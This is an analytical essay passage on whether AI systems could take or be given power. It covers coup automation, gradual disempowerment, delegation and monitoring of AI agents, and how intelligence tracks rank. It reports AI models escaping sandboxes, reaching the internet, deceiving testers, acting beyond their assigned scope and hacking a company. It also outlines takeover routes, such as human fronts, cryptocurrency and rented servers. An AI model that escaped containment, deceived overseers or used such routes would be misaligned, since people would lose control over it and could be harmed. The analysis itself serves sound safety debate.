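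The assumption of independence is doubtful for humans too. Plotters start by recruiting close friends and people who share their grievance, and the risk per person probably rises as they run out of both. People in the same organisation also share a mood. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the officers hate the government so much that none of them would report a plot, and a 50% chance that each would report it with probability 4%. The average risk per person is still 2%, but a plot of 100 now stays secret 51% of the time instead of 13%. Fear can make a plot harder to keep secret, because if one conspirator seems nervous, the others may hurry to confess before he does.

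Many people who take part in a coup also don't know that they are taking part. A colonel can order a company of soldiers to drive to the television station without telling them why. The number of people who have to keep the secret may already be small, so automation might not reduce it much. Automation could make a bigger difference a few hours later, when the soldiers find out what they are part of and have to decide whether to go on. Robots with the wrong training would carry on, whereas soldiers in mature democracies, according to Forethought, stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

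### What still needs people

All of this assumes that machines can do physical work, which has proved harder to automate than office work. Carvalho says one thing that sets AI apart from earlier technology is that it automates cognitive rather than physical tasks. Automating manual labour too would require mobile robots that can handle a wide range of jobs. Factories use more than four million industrial robots, but most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Both armies in the war in Ukraine use huge numbers of drones, but they still need large numbers of people to build, repair and launch them, and to fly most of them.

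Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, a million robots working around the clock would cost about $158 billion a year. At $1, they would cost less than $9 billion, which many governments could afford. But these prices don't measure what the robots can do, and Forethought accepts that building robots that match humans at every task will take significant technical progress. Robots also take much longer to copy than software. A developer with enough chips can start a million copies of a program almost immediately, but somebody has to build a million robots from motors, batteries and sensors, and for now most of the factories that make these parts need human workers.

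Software also depends on physical industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the West's dependence on Taiwan for advanced AI chips a critical vulnerability, and warns that a blockade or invasion could end the West's lead in AI. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If copies of their models rebelled, they would be running mostly on other companies' machines.

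The people who keep AI running have more leverage the sooner their absence would do damage. If electricity grid operators walked out, some data centres could be in trouble within days. If chipmakers stopped work, existing chips would keep running for years, so the strike would prevent growth in computing capacity long before it removed anyone from power. A ruler who only has to survive the first month after a coup can manage without a chip factory, but an AI system trying to outlast humanity would eventually need its own.

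Workers' power over a ruler also depends on their willingness to walk out. Power station engineers have usually kept working under governments that took power by force, because they had families to feed and feared being shot. A regime can depend on thousands of engineers without needing their approval, as long as they can't organise a refusal to work. Robot police would make organising harder even if the power stations still had human staff. So the slow progress of robots protects us less than it seems, particularly against a ruler who automates his police first.

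An AI system acting alone would also have trouble holding money and property. Money in a bank is a claim that the bank and the courts recognise, and courts don't currently recognise AI systems as owners. Karnofsky answers that human allies could hold the property. He adds that anyone can rent servers online without showing up in person, and that an AI system could sign contracts digitally and pay in cryptocurrency. This would probably work for a while, but an ally whose name is on the lease could keep the building, and the system couldn't sue him. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for laws that keep AI agents tied to human accountability, and if they worked, they would make it riskier for people to act as a front for an AI system.

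None of this would be much of a problem for a president. She can buy robots with public money and keep them in barracks the state already owns. A court or parliament could stop the payments, but only while there are still people willing to enforce its decision.

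## Whether people and institutions would give AI systems authority

If people choose to put an AI system in charge, it does not need to outmanoeuvre them or replace their police. Suppose one supermarket chain lets AI systems set its prices, pick its suppliers and plan its deliveries, and its costs fall. Other chains have to do the same or lose customers, and a government that sees its neighbours saving money this way faces similar pressure. The systems do not need to win status of their own, because each acts in the name of an organisation that customers and courts already recognise.

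The argument that people would give AI systems authority accepts most of what the critics say about where power comes from. If people can empower a ruler, as Arendt held, they can presumably empower software too. The two sides disagree about how much power people would give AI systems and whether they could take it back.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They suppose that AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump in ability and no plot among AI systems. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work, and they think this dependence may matter more. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn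 money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour about 60%.

From there they reason roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most jobs, including management, so organisations that use them outcompete those that don't.
2. Workers earn less, so what people want has less effect on what the economy produces.
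3. Strikes, resignations and refused orders lose their force, because AI systems can do the work anyway.
4. Organisations that no longer depend on people use their money and influence to shape laws and opinion, which makes human influence harder to defend everywhere else.
5. People can no longer command enough resources to change what happens, even if every AI system has done what its user asked.

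Organisations have several reasons to start giving AI systems authority. AI systems could eventually make faster and better decisions than people about investment and supplies, so a company that checked every one would fall behind. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and have to follow rules about their wages and safety, few of which apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it. After fifteen years of using AI to read scans, a hospital that wanted to go back to human radiologists might struggle to find any.

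Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture and politics. People might get their news, therapy and romance from AI systems. A harmful ideology has always needed enough living followers to spread it, but AI systems could keep one going without them. Politicians might keep their seats while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

One institution might not protect people from another. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state leverage over people, because they would depend on it for their income and the state would no longer depend on theirs. People might then live well but have little say or, in a harsher version of this future, AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy until some couldn't afford necessities.

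*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed a lot of supervision, people would keep plenty of bargaining power.

The claim that people who lose their jobs would also lose their influence needs more support too. Hanson compares humans in a machine economy to retired people, who do little paid work but own a large share of the stock market and vote more than the young do. Politicians are also reluctant to cut their pensions. But today's retirees live in societies that still need workers, most of whom hope to retire one day. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of human work is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That is fair, but for the same reason nobody has measured how much people's influence depends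 on their work. States that live off oil are the closest thing to a test, and their politics vary. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

### How hard competition would push

Patel likewise expects automated firms to beat their rivals in the ordinary way, by offering better or cheaper products. How soon this would happen depends on how large their advantage is. Suppose that firms which delegate to AI grow faster than other firms by $d$ a year and start with a share $s_0$ of the market. Their share $s$ after $t$ years is given by

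$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,e^{dt}$$

If firms that delegate to AI start with 1% of the market and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than their competitors, they need about 46 years to reach half of it. If they grow 50 points faster, they need about nine. Other firms would probably copy them well before that, so delegation could spread much faster than the original firms' market share grows.

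The advantage $d$ has to include the cost of mistakes. An AI purchasing department that costs almost nothing but sometimes orders the wrong steel might make $d$ negative, and then competition would favour firms that kept people in charge. However, a risk hurts a firm's competitive position only after something goes wrong. If delegating added 10 points to a firm's annual growth but carried a 2% chance each year of ruining it, about 82% of such firms would survive their first ten years. The survivors would then be about 2.7 times as large as a cautious rival that started at the same size, so their managers' decision to delegate would look wise.

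Competition also doesn't discourage a firm from harming outsiders unless somebody makes it pay for the harm. OpenAI's models hacked the start-up Hugging Face in 2026 (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If a victim can't recover its losses, the developer may grow just as fast. So the spread of delegation to AI systems wouldn't show that delegation was safe, and stricter liability could slow that spread.

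### Delegated work and delegated authority

A company delegates *work* to an AI system when a person can still accept or reject what the system produces, and *authority* when the system's decisions take effect unless someone intervenes. Software that drafts rejection letters for a manager to approve does delegated work, but if it also chooses which applicants to reject and sends the letters, it has authority over those applicants. The distinction fades when approval becomes a habit, as when a manager signs small purchase orders without reading them.

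Most figures on AI adoption measure use at work. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI at any given time from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21%, according to a government paper summarised by TechInformed. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so comparisons with earlier years are misleading (Federal Reserve, 2026). These figures also give every business equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when it weights firms by number of employees.

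Large companies have gone further and started to use agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of 1,719 people in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. In organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents beyond trials in at least one function, up from 27% the year before. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Almost three-quarters of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers, so the survey mostly reflects the views of senior staff. Respondents reported agents most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where people can often test the results.

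Only 37% of the respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive. Delegating to AI may give firms little advantage so far, but competition can also keep profits flat. If every haulage company saves money with AI and passes the savings on to its customers, none of them earns more, yet any company that stopped using AI would have higher costs than its rivals. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that firms are free to do without AI.

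Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delegated far more to AI than a typical company. Its *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 the company published a measure of this share, using a scale devised by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, a system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic worked these figures out from its own records, such as internal messages, so they need outside confirmation.

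Claude has formally been doing delegated work with a human in charge, but the oversight figures make this less clear, because software now approves nearly every individual action. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before it took effect and, of more than a billion decisions that month, blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reached a human each week, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Staff also see the agents' work in the course of their jobs, and people still choose the goals and can switch everything off.

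Human review has also become the slowest part of writing software at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in this position can speed up by checking less or by letting AI systems check one another, and it will feel pressure to do so if a rival does. AI systems can gain authority this way without anyone deciding to give it to them. Developers also encourage customers to trust AI systems with more of their work. In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told customers they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

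Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures of authority, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. The census and McKinsey figures don't include either measure.

### Trust in AI, and in people who use it

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Yet 66% of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. This suggests that many of them trusted AI at least some of the time, even if they would have said otherwise. The survey ended in January 2025, before most companies had any experience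 with AI agents.

In the same survey, 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. Disclosing it might have made others trust them less. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations that did or didn't disclose using AI. Disclosure consistently lowered trust. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when he admitted to grading with AI. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. It was larger when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the users disclosed it themselves. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to participants' feeling that using AI was a less legitimate way to do the job.

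These experiments measured trust in the human user rather than in the AI system. They suggest that people trust an organisation less when they find out that it lets AI act on its behalf. Organisations therefore have a reason to delegate to AI without telling customers, who then can't object. The loss of trust might also fade as AI use becomes ordinary, just as few people now think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet.

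Some people also become attached to AI systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days the company restored the model for paying customers. These users were something like allies of GPT-4o, although nothing suggests that it had set out to recruit them. They could embarrass OpenAI, but the company still controlled the servers, and in February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

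### Ministers, candidates and owners

A few politicians have offered AI systems what looks like public office. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella as his minister for artificial intelligence and said it would oversee public tenders to keep corruption out of them. Diella had far less authority than the title suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, and a government agency built it with help from Microsoft. In December, the agency's director was placed under house arrest in an investigation of rigged tenders. The allegations are unproven, but a system that judges tenders can't be relied on to prevent corruption if the people who maintain it are corrupt.

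Voters have shown little interest in AI candidates. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". An AI version of him would talk to constituents and gather their views, and he would vote in Parliament accordingly. He won 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make every decision. He received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the primary. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down the chatbot, which Miller had built with its tools, because it broke the company's rules on political campaigning. As mayor, Miller would have depended on OpenAI to keep VIC running.

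In both elections the law recognised only the human candidate, who could have ignored the software once in office. Both campaigns also looked like stunts, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would treat an ordinary politician who quietly followed AI advice without needing to put the AI system on the ballot.

No legal system appears to let an AI system own property or make a contract for itself. If a company's software orders a thousand chairs, the law treats the order as the company's. In a 2024 case, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, after it gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the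 Commission never proposed it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

Companies are legal persons that can own property, however, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let software control one. A person could set up a limited company, write into its founding agreement that it must do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resign. It is doubtful that courts would accept this, and legislators could change the law to prevent it. In any case, an AI system that runs an ordinary company for inattentive owners can do almost as much with the company's money, although the owners could still take it back.

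Some people expect the law to change, and think AI systems are more likely to gain power this way than through a coup. On this view, AI systems would win rights one at a time, earn money within existing institutions, and eventually hold most of the world's wealth and status, while still paying taxes and obeying courts. Human influence would shrink, perhaps to very little, but people might keep a respected place through trade, custom and their role in writing the laws. They might also use new technology to improve their own minds. AI systems could gain power this way even if the critics are right that power requires standing, because people would have granted them that standing.

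Trade doesn't necessarily protect people who own something valuable but whose labor nobody needs. Under the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the weaker party isn't guaranteed a living. If the land and energy that support one worker could instead run machines that produce more, the machines' owners will want those resources and have no use for the worker. The law can allow them to get the resources. English landowners, for example, enclosed most of their villages' remaining common land through acts of Parliament, where the villagers who grazed animals on that land had no vote. So even if AI systems always obeyed the law, people would need to keep a say in writing it.

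### Taking authority back

In 2026, some of the companies that had delegated the most to AI systems took back part of what they had delegated. In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

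Also in September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company halted training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It now bars internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another group of safety researchers, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

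OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in tests and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A manager might decide not to promote an employee for the same reasons.

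The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, less than two months later. It is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company has added monitoring and stricter filters, but customers now have a system that is more capable in ways relevant to a takeover than the one they had before the pause.

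On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted better safeguards first and has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

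These decisions show that companies can withdraw authority from AI systems and will sometimes do so even when this sets them back. But these were fairly easy cases. The pauses covered training, internal use and unreleased models, so customers kept the products they already used. When OpenAI took GPT-4o away from people who relied on it, the company backed down within days. The pauses were also short. A research company can leave its agents idle for eleven days if its staff can still do the work, or if the work can wait. If agents balanced supply and demand on an electricity grid, the operator couldn't pause them for even a few minutes unless people were ready to take over.

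Rivals haven't punished the companies much so far for promising to slow down, but six weeks may be too short for anyone to catch up. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the promises unsettled some start-ups that depend on the companies' models. But Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) argues that a slower pace could be good for shareholders. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying customers, so delaying training saves a lot of money. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a broker had also recommended them that day.

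A longer delay would be harder for a company to keep up alone. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on safety rules because careful companies will otherwise lose to reckless ones. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants legislation instead. Under one of his proposals, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September and rejected new rules. A federal law of this kind may therefore not pass soon.

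Stock markets have had a rule like this for years. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index, much of it within minutes, before prices recovered. American regulators then introduced automatic halts for individual shares whose prices move too fast. A halt stops everyone at once, so no trader loses business by obeying. But the algorithms resume trading when the halt ends, and no large investment bank could now go back to trading entirely by hand, even if its directors wanted to.

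Competition is therefore likely to allow brief pauses, and longer ones if a law binds every competitor. It makes permanent withdrawal much harder, because each year of delegation leaves fewer people who can do the work and more customers who depend on a machine's speed and price. An organisation that wants to remain able to withdraw has to keep employing people it doesn't strictly need and let them practise. Airlines do this with pilots, but regulators require it, and passengers would be alarmed if they stopped.

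## How closely intelligence tracks income and rank among humans

Critics of the takeover argument point out that physicists don't run the world, and their opponents reply that people with an IQ of 70 don't either. Both are right, and psychologists and economists have measured roughly how closely intelligence correlates with leadership, pay and holding office. They mostly use IQ tests or similar tests that armies give recruits. These average a person's results over several kinds of mental task, such as completing patterns, defining words and doing arithmetic. The tests leave out persuasion and bargaining, so they measure abstract ability better than intelligence in the broad sense.

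### Leaders, chief executives and politicians

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined results from 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. People in such samples often differ less in intelligence than the general population does, which lowers the measured correlation. Correcting for this raised the figure to 0.27. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the stronger leader about 59% of the time.

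The correlation between intelligence and leadership was about the same whether researchers judged leadership by results or by other people's opinions. But it was higher when they measured intelligence by asking others how clever the leader seemed than when they used a written test. Seeming clever may help a leader more than being clever does, or people may assume that whoever is in charge is clever.

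Sweden has better records of men's abilities than most countries because its army tested nearly all young men until the end of the 1990s. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, linked the army's records of cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability, which includes persistence and emotional stability, to almost every male chief executive in the country. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined. In a 2014 working paper, Adams and colleagues put the same group in the top 0.2% for pay, so for every man paid that well, about 25 were in the top 5% for traits. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the pay gap between chief executives and everyone else.

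Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" seems a little strong, since with a median in the top 5%, nearly half of these men could fall outside it. The researchers also suspect, according to Science Norway, that many of the most intelligent people don't want the job because of the pressure and uncertainty. If so, the record understates how much intelligence could help someone who did want power.

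Politicians are also more intelligent than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. A 2016 draft by Dal Bó and colleagues reported that the municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. This held when they compared politicians with others from the same family, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain it. But most municipal politicians have little power over anyone, and Swedish parties choose who goes on the ballot. The scores may therefore reflect what party officials look for more than who would win an open struggle for power.

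### What a modest correlation means at the extremes

Suppose that intelligence and income have a correlation $r$ of 0.3, close to the figure for leadership. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that both follow a bell curve (for income, this works better with its logarithm). Someone who is $x$ standard deviations above average in intelligence then has an expected income of

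$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=r\,x$$

A person 4 standard deviations above average has an IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 reaches. Their expected income is only 1.2 standard deviations above average, or about the 88th percentile. Individual incomes vary around that expectation by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 0.95 standard deviations, which is almost as much as in the whole population. So this person is about 12 times as likely as usual to be in the top 1% of earners, but the chance is still only about 12%.

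By the same rule, someone 4 standard deviations above average in income has an expected IQ of 118, which is bright but not rare. In a population of a million, about 32 people have an IQ above 160, and the chance that even one of them is among the 100 richest is only about 15%. Nearly all of the 100 richest come from the much larger group with moderately high intelligence, a few of whom also had the right connections, temperament and luck. The most intelligent people would therefore rarely be the most powerful, even if intelligence gave everyone a substantial advantage.

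### Whether ability levels off at the top

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that in Sweden intelligence counts for less among the rich than among everyone else, whereas this calculation assumes it counts equally for both. The study compared 59,387 men's army test scores from age 18 or 19 with their wages over 11 years around the age of 40, according to a passage quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023). Higher earners scored higher overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability stopped rising, at roughly 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

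The same pattern held, more weakly, for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their ability.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* uses a model by Denrell and Liu to explain how luck could produce a plateau. Agents with different levels of skill attempt something many times, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled agents gain little from this because they already succeed nearly every time. Moderately skilled agents who are lucky early can catch up with them, and because moderate skill is much more common, these agents take most of the top places. Agents slightly further down can then be more skilled on average than those at the top. Careers plausibly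 work like this when one good job leads to the next.

The data cover only men in one country, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) notes, and the top 1% includes only about 590 people. Wages also leave out much of what business owners make.

The economist Marko Terviö checked the result against similar Finnish records in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). He found that the two countries looked very similar up to the 90th percentile of earnings, but above that, Finnish ability kept rising. Men in the top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentile points higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and 29% of them were in the highest of the army's nine score bands. His data gave everyone in the top 1% the same typical wage each year, but this would tend to hide a rise at the top rather than create one. He called the difference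 between the countries a mystery, though he suggested that Swedish and Finnish recruits might have put different levels of effort into the test, or that tax rules might affect what counts as earnings.

Terviö then wrote a peer-reviewed reply with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, *Steeper at the Top* (2024), which covers more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about 1 standard deviation higher than median earners, and hardly any of the top 1% had very low scores. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints the abstract.

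If the correlation between ability and earnings is constant, average ability still rises more steeply near the top earnings percentiles, because those percentiles are further apart in standard deviations. A steepening curve alone therefore doesn't show that intelligence matters more at the top. With a correlation of 0.38, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average in ability, and those in the top 1% about 1 standard deviation above. Half of the rise above the median would occur within the top tenth of earners. The Finnish and Norwegian results roughly match this pattern in the upper half, so it is the Swedish results that need a special explanation.

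The curve's height matters more to the argument about power than its shape. In all three countries, the average top earner is only about 1 standard deviation above the middle, a level that roughly one man in six exceeds. Pay can also rise for reasons other than talent. In *"Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart"*, Böhm and colleagues found that wages in Swedish finance had risen sharply with no improvement in workers' measured talent.

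Invention seems to depend on intelligence more than pay does. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a pattern-completion test had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. This fits the distinction between inventing something (Jesty's cowpox remedy) and being paid (the king's money), though many of the patents presumably belong to the men's employers.

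### Too clever to lead

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for the group. People follow someone whose solutions they understand, and they challenge someone they can out-argue. In one version of his theory, people can understand a leader who is up to about 1 standard deviation more intelligent than they are. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the group scoring less than $z$ standard deviations above its average, then a leader at $z$ has an influence of

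$$\underbrace{\Phi(z)-\Phi(z-1)}_{\text{can follow}}\;-\;\underbrace{\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)}_{\text{can challenge}}$$

This is highest at $z=\tfrac12+\ln 2\approx1.2$, or about 18 IQ points above the group. At that level, about 31% of the group can follow what the leader says and 12% can challenge her. At $z=4$, almost nobody can challenge her, but only about one person in 760 can follow her.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested Simonton's theory on middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Each manager took a 12-minute IQ test, and about eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, rated the manager's leadership. The theory put the best IQ for leading these groups at about 124. Ratings rose steeply with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then levelled off and fell. A straight line explained on average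 only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and allowing for a curve added another 3.4%, so the usual straight-line analysis would have missed this pattern almost completely.

The study had 379 managers but IQ scores for only 171 of them. Those scores averaged about 111 and were roughly normally distributed, which implies that only 10 to 15 managers scored above 128, so the falling part of the study's curve is based on very few people. Very high or low intelligence also didn't make managers look worse on the styles people associate with bad leadership, although the theory predicted it would.

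The ratings measured opinions, too. Antonakis and colleagues say that a very intelligent leader may get better results than her staff give her credit for. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, yet the brightest presidents had won by the narrowest margins. Both findings are shaky, because presidents such as Lincoln never took an IQ test and anyone who estimates their intelligence already knows how they did. Antonakis and colleagues also expect the best IQ to be higher for a chief executive than for a middle manager, because the job involves more strategy and less daily contact with staff.

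### Clever people and clever nations

In *Hive Mind*, Garett Jones estimates that an extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for an individual, but an extra point in a nation's average IQ goes with about 6% higher income per person. As Dwarkesh Patel summarises the explanation, people in more intelligent societies cooperate more, save more and can organise the production of things like semiconductors, which has spillover benefits for their neighbours.

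Averaging explains part of the contrast between individuals and countries. In a country of 50 million, individual luck largely cancels out, so the correlation between average intelligence and average income could be close to 1 even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. But averaging wouldn't raise the income difference per point from 1% among individuals to 6% among countries. That increase, rather than the higher correlation, is the evidence for spillovers, but only if the national scores are sound and intelligence is what makes the countries rich.

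There are good reasons to doubt both the national IQ scores and the claim that they explain national income. Many of the scores come from a collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, which relied on small and unrepresentative samples for many poor countries. Its original figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in Spain with learning disabilities. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn's widely quoted average for sub-Saharan Africa had left out many studies with higher scores. International school tests cover fewer countries but use better samples, and countries that score higher on them also tend to be richer. However, prosperity itself raises test scores through better food, health and schooling. In many rich countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

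Institutions can also affect income more than any plausible difference in intelligence. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and by most estimates income per person is now more than 20 times as high in the South as in the North. Spillovers from intelligence probably exist, since an engineer gets more done among competent colleagues, but six to one is best treated as an upper limit.

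If Jones is even partly right, people who study individual careers miss most of what intelligence does. Trevithick's engine made other people rich. Similarly, a brilliant AI system whose discoveries everyone can use might add more to human power than to its own. A large population of AI systems that cooperated mainly with each other could keep more of the benefit.

### From human scores to AI

Even the best of these studies compares people with other people. IQ scores are ranks, converted to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning on this scale, so the formula for expected income can't be applied to a superintelligent AI.

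Differences between people are also small compared with the differences that matter in this debate. A correlation depends partly on how much people vary, which is why Judge and colleagues corrected theirs. If intelligence varied $u$ times as much, while its effect per unit and the spread of everything else stayed the same, a correlation of $r$ would become

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

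With $r$ at 0.27 and $u$ at 10, the new correlation is 0.94. If some agents were vastly more intelligent than others, intelligence could determine nearly everything, even though it determines so little among humans. Low correlations among humans are therefore weak evidence that superintelligence would bring little power. But the formula assumes that each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the last. If ability levels off at the top, as in Sweden, or starts to hurt, as among Simonton's leaders, the formula fails at the very high levels of intelligence we need it for.

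AI systems would also have fewer of the limits that keep clever people out of the top 1%. A person has one career of about 40 years. If the person with an IQ of 160 could have 1,000 careers, each with independent luck, their expected income in the most successful one would be about 4.3 standard deviations above average, which only nine people in a million exceed. An AI system that could run 1,000 copies might get something like those 1,000 attempts. The copies' luck would not be fully independent, since they would share blind spots, and banks and employers would be on their guard after a few hundred failed approaches. Still, luck explains much of why the most intelligent people aren't the most powerful, and it would be a smaller obstacle for an agent that could try many times.

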